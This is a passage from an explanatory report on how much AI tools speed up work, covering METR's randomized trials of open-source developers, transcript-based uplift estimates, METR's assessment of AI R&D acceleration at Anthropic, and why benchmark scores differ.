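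The MIT study uses a lower standard than the other tests. Its raters judged whether a manager would accept an answer, while GDPval's experts compared each deliverable with a professional's. GPT-4o won or tied only 12.4% of those comparisons. In the MIT study, a pool that includes many weaker models produced work of at least average quality about half the time. The tasks differ too, but a gap that large suggests that the MIT raters were lenient. Without a professional's version for comparison, raters may also miss errors or omissions in a plausible answer.

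The selection of tasks also helps the models. GPT-4 removed tasks if it predicted that a language model would cut the time needed by less than 10%. This threshold is low, but it excludes work where AI has nothing to offer. The models also only had to produce text, so they could not submit corrupt files or inconsistent images, as many agents did on the Remote Labor Index.

Text-based tasks make up a much larger share of some jobs than others, so success rates on them don't show which jobs AI is closer to replacing. Models did best in installation, maintenance and repair, with a success rate of 73%, and worst in law, with 47%. But a mechanic's text-based tasks are presumably things like writing up an inspection or planning a maintenance schedule, which are a small part of the work, while reading and writing make up much of a lawyer's job. Mertens and colleagues say that their success rates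 do not translate into shares of jobs automated, partly because of "last mile" costs, the expense of fitting a system to a particular workplace.

Unlike those of the other tests, the study's results do not depend on one employer's taste or on what a grading program can check, because it used thousands of tasks and raters from all kinds of occupations. A lenient standard raises the scores but need not distort the trend, as long as the raters were equally lenient toward old and new models. Newer models beat older ones by a similar margin on short and long tasks, and at all three standards of quality.

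For many workers, though, the most relevant answers may be those rated 4 to 6, which are useful after edits. Mertens and colleagues count these as failures because they study automation. Such an answer could still save a worker time if it were quick to correct, but the raters judged only how much editing it needed, and nobody timed the editing.

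## METR's 2025 trial of programmers working with and without AI

METR timed programmers doing their ordinary work with and without the AI tools of February to June 2025. The trial measured uplift, the effect of AI on a person's speed, and the times included writing prompts, waiting for answers and correcting the results. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports that tasks took 19% longer when the programmers were allowed to use AI, although they thought it had made them faster.

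### From a to-do list to a coin flip

The 16 developers were regular contributors to large open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 changes to its code. The average project had 1.1 million lines of code and was about ten years old. The projects included stdlib-js and hypothesis, which METR also used in its August 2025 study of unmergeable code.

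Each developer listed work they wanted to do on their project, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and split anything that would take more than two hours. They predicted how long each task would take with AI and without it. METR then flipped a simulated coin for each task to decide whether the developer could use AI. If so, they could use any AI tool, or none if they thought it wouldn't help. Otherwise, they could use search engines but not generative AI.

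The developers did the tasks in any order they liked and usually recorded their screens. They submitted each change to the project, normally had another developer review it, and made any corrections the reviewer asked for. They then reported how long they had worked before and after the review.

For example, stdlib-js has a function that splits text into sentences. Given "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!", it counted the extra exclamation marks as sentences. The developer expected the fix to take an hour without AI and 45 minutes with it. The coin flip assigned the task to be done without AI, and the fix took 24 minutes, with no corrections after review.

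Some earlier studies counted lines of code or submitted changes. These counts can rise without anyone getting more done, because AI may write wordier code or a developer may split one change into three. METR avoided this problem by fixing the list of tasks before randomly assigning each one to be done with or without AI.

METR gave most of the developers a subscription to Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI chat and an agent that can search files, edit them and run commands. It also trained each developer in a 30-minute call. In the recordings METR analysed, developers used Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 59% of the AI-allowed tasks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 23%. The developers finished 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without, which took an average of two hours each.

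METR paid the developers $150 an hour. A bonus for each finished task would have rewarded speed, but it could also have tempted them to split up their tasks or submit worse code.

### How METR calculated the 19%

The simplest calculation divides the average time for AI-allowed tasks by the average time for the others. By that method AI-allowed tasks took 34% longer. But the coin flips had happened to put slightly bigger tasks in the AI group. Developers had predicted that those tasks would take 116 minutes on average without AI, compared with 106 minutes for the rest. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with a regression:

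log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F + ε

T is the time a task took, and F is the developer's forecast for doing it without AI. AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, and ε is the variation that the forecast and the random assignment don't explain. β measures the effect of allowing AI on tasks with the same forecast. The percentage change in time is e^β − 1, so the published 19% increase corresponds to a β of about 0.174.

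A task that would take an hour without AI would therefore take about 71 minutes with AI allowed. METR (2026) gives a confidence interval of 2% to 39% for the slowdown, or 61 to 83 minutes for the same task. If AI had no effect, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about 3% of the time. So a slowdown on these tasks is likely, but its size is very uncertain.

The site Second Thoughts describes the result as a 19% decrease in productivity, but if each task takes 19% longer, a developer finishes about 16% fewer tasks per hour (1/1.19 = 0.84).

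The 19% slowdown is the effect of being allowed to use AI, which differs from the effect of using it. In the recordings, developers used no AI on 16.4% of the tasks where it was allowed, and used it on 3 of the 54 tasks where it was forbidden. Permission therefore raised AI use by about 78 percentage points. If permission affected completion time only through AI use, the slowdown was roughly 25% on tasks where permission led developers to use AI.

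### Forecasts and beliefs

METR asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result and offered most of them up to $50, and some up to $100, for accurate predictions. After the trial, it asked the developers how much AI had changed their speed. The table restates all the answers for a task that takes an hour without AI.

| Source | Change in time | One-hour task |
|---|---|---|
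| Economists' forecast | −39% | 37 min |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 37 min |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 46 min |
| Developers' belief afterwards | −20% | 48 min |
| Measured | +19% | 71 min |

Even after doing the work, the developers misjudged AI's effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points. Their estimate was also far outside the confidence interval, which began at a 2% slowdown. METR (2025) therefore considers the evidence for the misjudgement stronger than the evidence for the slowdown, and the misjudgement more likely to hold in other settings. METR thought about leading its announcement of the trial with the misjudgement, but decided against it because it was confident in its measurement of the slowdown and didn't want to play down a result that conflicted with its own expectations.

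The question about past speed was not ideal. Developers gave one figure for all their tasks, as many as 28, in an exit survey, and METR held the exit interviews up to six weeks after the last task. The recruiting material also called the project a "Human Uplift Pilot", which may have suggested that METR expected a speedup. But the developers' forecasts for each task were too optimistic by a similar amount, so poor memory can't fully explain the error.

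The developers had a good sense of which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, with or without AI. They could also tell, to some extent, where AI would help most. They did not slow down on tasks where they expected AI to save at least a third of the time, and they slowed down most where they expected the least benefit. They mainly misjudged how much AI would help overall, and might have avoided much of the lost time by using it only where they expected a large gain.

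This makes surveys of AI's benefits hard to interpret. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, and the median respondent said AI made their work three times as fast. Respondents reported a smaller increase in the *value* of their work, 1.4 to 2 times, since people also use AI for quick extra tasks that matter little. METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, reported the smallest increase in value of any group.

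Nobody knows whether people misjudge newer tools by the same 40 points, so it would be a mistake to subtract that amount from survey answers about them. For example, a reported threefold speedup means 67% less time, which the subtraction would reduce to a saving of 27%. As far as METR knows, its 2025 trial is the only study that has compared a survey with a field experiment on the same people and the same measure. Surveys generally report larger gains than experiments, but most of the relevant experiments are older, so better tools may explain part of the difference.

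### Where the time went

METR paid people to label 143 hours of screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds. It then removed recordings with technical faults, cheating or times that didn't match the developers' reports, which left 84 hours covering 74 tasks.

With AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and a larger share prompting the AI, waiting for it and checking its output. They were also idle, with no activity on the screen, for somewhat more of the time. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of their time, or six minutes of a 71-minute task. Waiting took about 4%, or three minutes, so neither alone explains the whole slowdown.

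These figures may not represent all the tasks, because the labellers started with the shorter recordings and many developers didn't record small corrections after a review.

Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and all of them said they had to modify AI code. Three quarters read every line, and 56% often had to make major changes. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then deleted everything and did it by hand.

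### Twenty-one possible explanations

Becker and colleagues went through 21 possible reasons for the slowdown, using the recordings, interviews, surveys and comparisons between groups of tasks.

| Verdict | Explanations |
|---|---|
| Probably contributed | Too much optimism about AI; developers' familiarity with their projects; large and complex projects; unreliable AI output; unwritten knowledge that the AI lacked |
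| Unclear | Overuse of AI because of the trial; unusual choice of tasks; larger tasks when using AI; order of the tasks; which developers took part; preferring ease to speed; weaker first submissions; poor use of the tools; waiting for the AI; weak elicitation |
| Probably did not contribute | Unfamiliar editor; cheating or leaving AI unused; unfinished tasks; how METR measured time; how it calculated the effect; outdated models |

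METR calls this analysis speculative because each comparison uses only part of an already small set of tasks. Testing 21 explanations also makes it likely that a few will look right by chance.

Nobody had to use AI, so developers who noticed that it was wasting time could have stopped. One reason the slowdown persisted is that developers believed AI was helping. Another may be that they found the work more pleasant. One said it felt like less effort, though another noticed no difference, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. Choosing a slower but less tiring method could be reasonable, but the developers were not knowingly giving up speed for comfort, because they said they had been faster with AI.

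Weak elicitation is still a possible cause of the slowdown. In Cursor, the model normally wrote only a few thousand tokens. A system that made many attempts and used another model to pick the best might have been more reliable, though programmers would have waited longer. Becker and colleagues point out that earlier studies found speedups with equally modest use of the models, so this alone can't explain why their result was different.

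### Practice with Cursor

Critics of the trial often argued that the developers were still learning to use Cursor. Only 44% had used it before, though 93% had used language models. If it takes months to learn to use a coding agent well, the trial measured the time developers lose while learning.

METR found little sign that practice with AI tools reduced the slowdown. Developers who already knew Cursor slowed down about as much as those who didn't. The slowdown was also similar when METR excluded up to the first eight tasks each developer did with AI, and developers showed no clear improvement over their first 50 hours of using Cursor. METR's staff thought the developers were about as good at using Cursor as the staff were.

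One developer with more than 50 hours of experience worked roughly 25% faster with AI. After METR published the paper, a second developer reported having had more than 100 hours of experience before the trial, which was more than they had first said. This developer had slowed down, so the speedup for the two together is about zero. Two people are too few to show whether that much experience helps. The trial is fairly good evidence that developers don't learn to work faster with AI in a few dozen hours, but it can't rule out large gains after several hundred. Becker and colleagues say that much more experience might produce a speedup.

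### Sixteen developers and one average

The trial had only 16 programmers, but they completed 246 tasks, and METR compared each programmer's work with AI to the same programmer's work without it. This removes much of the noise that would come from comparing fast programmers with slow ones. It also kept the study affordable. METR paid the programmers $150 an hour, so the tasks alone cost about $74,000, and halving the width of the confidence interval would take about four times as many tasks.

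Recht (2025) objects to calling the study a randomized controlled trial because all 16 developers worked under both conditions, with no separate control group. That isn't a flaw in itself, since METR randomly assigned tasks to the two conditions. But he also argues that one task can affect the next. A developer may be tired by the fourth task of the day, or better with the tool by the eighth, and developers chose the order after learning which tasks allowed AI. If they did the tasks without AI while they were fresh and left the others for the evening, AI would look slower than it was.

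METR accepts that this is possible and lists the order of tasks among the factors whose effect is unclear. No developer reported working in that way, but METR didn't see their whole working day. Randomizing the order as well would have removed the problem but made the work less natural.

Recht also criticizes the regression for assuming that AI changes everyone's speed by the same percentage. The effect seemed to vary, as METR estimated that AI slowed 75% of the developers but not the rest. An average can still be meaningful when individual effects differ, but this one describes 16 particular people. If AI had no effect and each developer were equally likely to come out faster or slower, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4 would occur about 8% of the time. This test is cruder because it ignores the size of each effect, but it shows that the evidence is weaker when the unit of analysis is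 developers instead of tasks.

METR found a similar slowdown when it added a separate baseline for each developer and when it left out the forecasts. Most other ways of calculating the uncertainty gave similar intervals, but resampling developers and then their tasks gave a somewhat wider one. The lower limit is only 2%, so a slightly wider interval could include zero.

Recht would have preferred plain averages and the raw data. METR has since published the data, and *Effect of AI on programming productivity* (Reinhart, 2025) uses them in a statistics exercise. He suggests a model in which both the developers' usual speed and the effect of AI can vary from person to person. That answers the objection to assuming the same effect for everyone, but no model can recover what would have happened if the developers had done their tasks in a different order.

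### Experts on their own code

The developers were also unusually hard to help. They knew their projects so well that they could often see the solution at once, while the AI lacked information that nobody had written down. One developer said an odd line of code had to stay so that older data would still work, and that the model had no access to that information.

The programmers' ratings of the tasks support this explanation. The slowdown was larger on familiar kinds of tasks and smaller on unfamiliar ones. One programmer who had never used Git hooks, small programs that run automatically when a developer saves changes to a project, estimated that the task would have taken three more hours without AI. METR collected these ratings only in the second half of the trial, so the evidence is moderate.

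Under GDPval's time formula, the faster a programmer can do a task alone, the more often the AI must succeed to save them time. Suppose running the AI and checking its work takes half an hour. A newcomer who would need five hours alone saves time if the AI's success rate is above 10% (0.5/5), while a maintainer who would need one hour saves time only if it is above 50%. A newcomer would probably also take longer to check the result, but the difference in working time can be very large, as it was between contractors and maintainers on METR's own code.

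Developers also had more to check because these projects expect tests, documentation and a consistent style, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet's submissions lacked in METR's August study. In a throwaway program, a developer could have accepted much more of the AI's code unchanged.

Earlier studies had found gains of 21% to 65%, by various measures. In one of them, programmers built a basic web server 56% faster with AI, but the task was small and self-contained, and models had probably seen many similar programs in training. None of the earlier studies that Becker and colleagues reviewed combined real tasks, experienced developers on familiar projects, and a list of tasks fixed in advance. The earlier findings are therefore compatible with METR's, and METR says its result does not rule out large speedups on new projects or unfamiliar code.

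### Whether the work was the same

The tasks were set beforehand, but developers still had some choice over how much work to do on each. When adding a new feature, for example, they could decide how many cases to handle and how many tests to write. If AI made developers more ambitious, they may have taken longer because they did more.

There is some evidence that AI slowed developers down by leading them to do more work on each task. When they could use AI, they wrote 47% more code for each hour that a task was expected to take without it. The difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.16), and AI code is often longer without doing more. Some developers said that AI had led them to make tedious improvements they would otherwise have skipped, while others said it never changed their plans. Those who reported that their tasks had grown slowed down less than the others, which is the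 opposite of what we would expect if larger tasks had caused the slowdown.

METR judged the code submitted with and without AI to be of similar quality, and all the developers said they submitted only high-quality work. After review, developers spent an average of 15 minutes on corrections to AI-allowed tasks and 9 minutes on the others, again not a significant difference.

This objection is harder to dismiss than the one about practice. If the work done with AI allowed was worth about a fifth more, the added value would offset the measured loss of time. A blind comparison of the finished code by outside maintainers could have shown whether the extra code was useful. METR did not run one for this trial, though it later did for fixes from SWE-bench Verified.

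### Reported time and recorded time

The main result relies on times that developers reported themselves. Although the study found that they judged their own speed poorly, reporting how long a task took is much easier than estimating how long it would have taken without AI. METR also checked the reports against screen recordings. For the tasks with recordings, the slowdown was 24% by the developers' reports and 25% by the length of the recordings.

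Hourly pay gave developers a reason to work slowly or report too much time, but this would create a false slowdown only if they did it more on the AI-allowed tasks. They might have done so unintentionally, for example by reading something else while the AI worked and returning late. That delay would be a real drawback of working with such a tool, unless the trial made it more common than usual.

About 11% of the tasks had not been reviewed by the end of the study, so METR had to estimate how much correction they would need. It tested two extreme assumptions by adding an hour of corrections to every unreviewed task in one group and none in the other, then reversing the groups. The slowdown was 14% under one assumption and 23% under the other. Among developers who had not accidentally left any assigned task unfinished, the slowdown was 21%.

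### A result about early 2025

A developer can lose time using an AI that can write most of the code. In the August study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet working alone sometimes passed every test, but METR judged none of the code that METR reviewed ready to merge. In the trial, a person did the remaining work, and that time was included in the total for tasks done with AI. The 19% slowdown therefore measures how much longer developers took with AI. It doesn't measure how much of their work an agent could do alone or what share of tasks agents failed.

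The result also depends on tools that developers have since replaced. Participants did most of the tasks in February and March 2025, with models that made many mistakes and needed close supervision. Becker and colleagues already expected that more reliable or faster systems could speed up the same developers on the same projects. By February 2026, METR thought AI was probably helping developers more than it had a year earlier. Its follow-up estimates suggested a speedup, but METR considered them unreliable.

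## Why METR's follow-up trial could not give a clear answer

In August 2025, METR began a second trial to find out whether newer tools had changed the 19% slowdown it had measured earlier that year. It used almost the same method, deciding at random for each task whether the developer could use AI. METR (2026) reports data from 57 developers on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. The developers had a median of ten years' experience, and ten of them had taken part in the first trial. METR recruited the other 47 from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. It paid everyone $50 an hour, down from $150 in the first trial.

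| Group | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval | One-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 71 min |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 49 min |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 58 min |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so neither result rules out that AI had no effect. The new recruits gained less, which is odd because METR had expected AI to help more on small, new projects than on large, mature ones. But even if AI helped both groups equally, a difference this large would occur by chance about a third of the time.

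The evidence that something changed between the two trials is stronger. If AI's effect had stayed the same and the two estimates were independent, a swing from developers taking 19% more time with AI to taking 18% less would occur only about 2% of the time. But six of the original 16 developers did not return, and those who did may have submitted different kinds of tasks.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the new data as a sign that recent models speed developers up materially, but calls the trial's method "now unreliable". METR is more cautious in its fuller account, where it treats the numbers as very weak evidence for the size of the change and bases its belief in a larger speedup on conversations with the participants.

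### Developers and tasks that stayed out of the trial

Many open-source developers began using agents such as Claude Code and Codex during 2025, and a growing share told METR that they would not want to do half their work without AI, even for pay and on tasks they chose themselves. Developers who refused for this reason probably expected AI to help them a lot, so the trial mostly kept those whom AI helps less. This makes the measured speedup too small.

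Of the developers who did take part, between 30% and 50% told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. These choices also lower the measured speedup. Developers in the first trial had some sense of where AI would help most, so the withheld tasks probably included many with large gains.

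The pay cut probably made both problems worse, because it gave developers less reason to work without AI. METR thinks rising expectations of AI mattered more. Pay and expectations changed at the same time, so the trial cannot separate their effects.

Some developers were less likely to finish a task if METR had assigned it to be done without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they gave up on the slowest ones, the no-AI tasks they did finish were unusually quick, which again makes AI's benefit look smaller. Adjusting for the developers' forecasts corrects for tasks they knew would be long, but not for tasks that turned out harder than they expected.

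Agents also made it hard to measure how long a task took. Suppose an agent works on a bug for 40 minutes while the developer writes unrelated documentation, and the developer then spends ten minutes checking the fix. The developer could report 50 minutes or ten. If the fix would have taken 50 minutes by hand, reporting 50 shows no gain, while reporting ten shows an 80% saving. Ten is more accurate if the documentation went as fast as usual, so counting the waiting time understates the speedup. Developers who forget to count short interruptions would overstate it.

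Two other problems could bias the estimates, but the direction is unclear. Some developers chose different types of tasks once they had agents, and some delivered work of a different quality, with either more or less documentation or testing. In these cases, time saved is a poor measure of value gained. METR considers these problems, along with the unfinished tasks and the uncertain times, less severe than the missing developers and tasks. Overall, it thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on AI's true effect.

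### How withheld tasks can hide a large speedup

Random assignment makes a fair comparison between the tasks that developers submit. It provides no information about tasks that they leave out. Consider an invented developer with ten tasks:

| Tasks | Each without AI | Each with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 8 ordinary tasks | 2 hours | 1.9 hours |
| 2 tasks that suit AI | 10 hours | 1 hour |

All ten tasks would take 36 hours without AI and 17.2 hours with it, a saving of 52%. METR's regression weights all tasks equally regardless of length, which would give an average saving of 39%. But if the developer withholds the two tasks that suit AI, the trial will show a saving of only 5%, and recruiting more such developers won't change that.

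The bias is smaller if only some developers withhold tasks. If 40% of developers withheld both tasks and the rest submitted everything, the trial would find a saving of 29%, still most of the true 39%. This supports METR's view that the bias is limited because only a minority of developers and tasks seem to be affected. Withheld tasks alone are therefore unlikely to have reduced a very large average speedup to the 4% measured for new recruits. The developers who refused to take part could have a larger effect, but the trial has no data on them.

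### A reanalysis of the data

METR published the data from both trials. A blogger, TFD (2026), used the data from the second trial to examine how much AI's effect varied, in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*. AI reduced task time by 6% over the whole sample. The reduction was 12% on tasks that developers had expected to take at least an hour longer without AI, and 5% on the others.

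The two figures are consistent with developers withholding the tasks where AI would have helped most. They are weak evidence of this, though, because TFD tried several ways of dividing the tasks and favoured one that gave a large difference. The analysis also has no margins of error.

TFD next fitted a model that estimates a usual speed and a benefit from AI for each developer. The average reduction in task time was 7%, and the largest for any developer was 25%. The largest of 57 uncertain estimates tends to be too high by chance, although this type of model reduces the problem by pulling extreme estimates toward the average.

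TFD makes a rough correction for selection. It assumes that half of the tasks and half of the developers are missing, and that the missing ones resemble those with the largest gains in the data. The corrected reduction is about 20%, which TFD offers as an illustration, not a best guess.

The true effect could be much larger than 20% if developers withheld many tasks like one that takes 20 hours without AI and two with it. That is a 90% reduction, far more than the correction assumes. No analysis of the submitted tasks would reveal the larger effect.

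### Six other ways to measure the effect

METR listed six approaches it might use instead. METR itself describes the drawbacks of assigning each developer to work either with or without AI. Most of the other drawbacks in the table are based on problems in earlier studies.

| Approach | Main strength | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter, more intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay | More developers follow the rules and submit all their work | High cost per task, and a few days may not be typical |
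| Records of ordinary AI use | Plentiful data on how people actually work | No comparison with the same work done without AI |
| Questionnaires combined with time-use studies | Cheap, and they can ask about the value of the work | People misjudge how much AI speeds them up |
| Fixed tasks that METR sets | Nobody can withhold a task | Developers no longer work on their own projects |
| Tests of agents working alone | Repeatable for each new model | No measurement of a person working with the agent |
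| Random assignment of developers, who use AI for everything or nothing | No reason to withhold particular tasks | More keen users refuse, and the trial needs more people |

Fixed tasks would remove the largest known distortion among people who take part, but they would also remove the real work on large, old codebases that made METR's first trial unusual. AI often does better on small, self-contained tasks than on changes to a codebase with a million lines of old code, so the result might be too favourable to AI.

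Assigning each developer to work only with AI or only without it would still leave a selection problem, because someone who hesitates to do one task by hand is even less likely to agree to weeks without AI. Researchers also could no longer compare the same developer's tasks with and without AI.

The simplest remedy is to pay developers more, and METR's first trial, which paid $150 an hour, had fewer complaints of this kind. But the pay needed to get developers to cooperate will rise as AI becomes more useful, because someone who can do 20 hours of work in two with AI gives up far more by working without it than someone who saves 20 minutes.

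### Estimates from records of agents' work

In February 2026, METR (2026) tried a cheaper method on its own staff. Seven technical employees supplied 5,305 transcripts of their work with Claude Code in January. A METR researcher estimated each employee's daily time with the agent by adding up the ten-minute periods in which the employee typed at least one message. Each period counted only once, even if the employee was using several agents, so the researcher did not have to divide time between parallel tasks.

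GPT-4o shortened the transcripts, and GPT-5 then estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to get the same results without AI. Its instructions were to ignore failed work, time spent setting up agents and bugs the agents had introduced. Dividing the estimated time without AI by the time with AI gave a "time savings factor" between about 1.5 and 13, depending on the employee.

The judge's estimates were usually within a factor of two or three of human estimates, but the researcher had only 34 human estimates for comparison. Its estimates also tended to be too high. When several employees estimated their own time savings for a few days, every answer was below the figure calculated from their transcripts. Developers in the first trial had overestimated their speedup, so the employees' own estimates may also be too high, and the calculated figures are probably well above the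 truth.

Even an accurate speedup factor would overstate the gain in productivity. In METR's example, a researcher spends four hours coding at four times the usual speed and four hours in meetings. The coding would have taken 16 hours by hand, so the eight-hour day contains 20 hours' worth of work, a gain of 2.5 times. But people also use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. For one METR employee, such work made up about 47% of the estimated time in a small sample of code changes. If half of the researcher's 16 hours of coding were such work and had no value, the gain would fall to 1.5 times.

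METR therefore calls the factors a "soft upper bound" on uplift. If someone has a factor of two, a tenfold gain is implausible, but we can't tell whether they gained anything, because the time without AI is estimated rather than measured.

In the transcripts, the employee with the highest factor ran an average of at least 2.3 main agents at once, while the others ran between 1.05 and 1.52. Running more agents may have caused the higher factor, or this employee may have had more work that was easy to divide. METR's trial had developers complete tasks one at a time, so it may have understated what people gain from running agents in parallel. METR wants future trials to let developers work this way.

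Epoch AI similarly used AI judges to estimate how much effort went into the code of OpenAI's Codex. It also treats the result as an upper bound on time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built differently.

The amount of code is an even cruder measure. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers each contributed eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but says this almost certainly overstates the true gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used standard economic models to argue that the increase still implies an uplift by a factor of more than two from coding agents alone. His argument assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Both of METR's 2025 studies of programming give reason to doubt that, since agents often wrote wordy code and developers wrote more code per task with AI.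 Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR first asked how much faster Anthropic's models were improving, and then how much of the change was due to AI. The work, described in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), ran from August 12 to October 29 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff. They examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the analysis.

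Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic is developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year ago, but omits the restriction to well-specified tasks. The restriction matters because models have been weaker on work that needs judgment. METR considers the link between progress on well-specified tasks and wider, real-world ability uncertain.

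The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, and leaves out the choice of models and assumptions about how the difficulty of the benchmark tasks is distributed. With other reasonable choices, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

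Including models from all developers lowers the estimate from 1.9 to 1.4. METR gives two possible explanations, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which is right. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier results, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. In that case, adding the competitors' models could distort the comparison, and 1.9 might still be the better estimate for Anthropic.

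The choice of models also affects the shape of the trend. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. With only public models, one could still argue that progress had jumped once, when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, and then continued at the old rate. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) replotted METR's graph and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also fits well. This would still be an acceleration, but a forecaster should not expect the jump to repeat every year.

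These differences also matter for policy because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, provided that AI is a plausible cause. In August, Anthropic publicly said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. Brinsa reports that METR calculated 1.97 for one indicator from the private version of the same report. An estimate with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8 cannot show whether the true value is above or below two. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed their early warning threshold.

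### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If progress has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the rise, but it thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people now tried ideas they used to skip because each took a day or two to program. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause.

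nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments that goes back to that year, offers a different explanation. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. Nobody credited coding agents, which were not good enough at the time. Anthropic's models show a similar change about a year later, so they may have gained from the same training method after a delay.

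This fits METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025. It is less clear whether the same method could keep progress at double the old rate through October 2026. METR thinks AI had become the main cause by then, but readers cannot check its reasons because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information from the assessment, removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including key intermediate measurements and estimates of algorithmic progress. Anthropic said this information could help other developers move faster. METR decided its own conclusions, but the public has to trust its judgment on this question, where outside evidence is weakest.

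METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. It acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies.

### From faster progress to faster researchers

Doubling progress differs from doubling a researcher's speed. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, gives a rough conversion in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. A model's abilities depend on its training compute and on better methods, which let developers get more from the same compute. If compute grows no faster than before, methods must improve more than twice as fast to double overall progress. Cotra puts this at two to three times as fast, after allowing for uncertainty about the speedup and AI's share of it.

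Finding better methods takes researchers' labour L and computing power for experiments C. In Cotra's simple model, both are equally important:

rate of improvement ∝ L^0.5 × C^0.5

With the same computing power, doubling the rate takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra then allows for each improvement being harder to find than the last and arrives at an uplift of perhaps ten. In informal emoji polls, Anthropic's staff put their own speedup at about 12 times on average.

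The agreement between 10 and 12 is weaker support than it seems. If the exponent on labour were 0.7 instead of 0.5, the range of four to nine would shrink to about 2.7 to 4.8. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. In an earlier review, METR (2026) found that a survey of Anthropic's staff gave little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its sample size and framing and partly because such answers are hard to calibrate. People may also answer for the tasks on which they use AI most, which are the tasks the transcripts cover.

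Tracking a whole company's progress avoids several of the trial's problems. It includes the most enthusiastic users and the tasks they would never do by hand, and how they divide their time between agents doesn't affect the measurement. But nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed over the same months without AI. A company could partly address this by giving each new internal model to randomly chosen teams a few weeks before the other teams. That would measure only the new model's advantage over the previous one, and the comparison would be less clear because teams share code and learn from each other's results.

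## Why the same models score so differently

GPT-5.5 solved 82.6% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and won or tied 84.9% of its comparisons on GDPval, but it fully passed only 24.0% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam and 6.3% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. The scores may differ because the tests vary in how strict they are, how much information they give the model, or how well their setup lets it work. The model may also be much better at some kinds of work than at others.

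Another benchmark, APEX-Agents from the company Mercor, helps separate these causes. Its 480 tasks in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law take experts about two hours each. In one task that Brand and Burnham describe, the agent must decide whether the data exposed in a breach counts as personal data under European privacy law. The relevant documents are in a file system that also holds another client's files and the privacy laws of other countries.

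| Evaluation | Source of tasks | Context supplied | Standard for success | Grader | Human help | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Past issues in open-source projects | Issue and all the code | Passes every hidden test | Program | None | Working code |
| METR's time-horizon suite | Mostly tasks built for testing | Complete instructions | Reaches a set score | Program | None | Task length at 50% success |
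| METR's maintainer review | SWE-bench Verified issues | Issue and all the code | Fit to merge | Project maintainers | None | Acceptable code |
| GDPval | New tasks from professionals | Full brief and only the files needed | At least as good as a professional's version | Experts in the occupation | None | Quality of a single deliverable |
| APEX-Agents | New tasks from professionals, made harder for models | Full brief and many irrelevant files | Matches a list of facts | AI model | None | Analysis in three professions |
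| Agents' Last Exam | Experts' past projects | Material the expert selects | Meets every checked requirement | Automatic checks | None | Results that can be checked |
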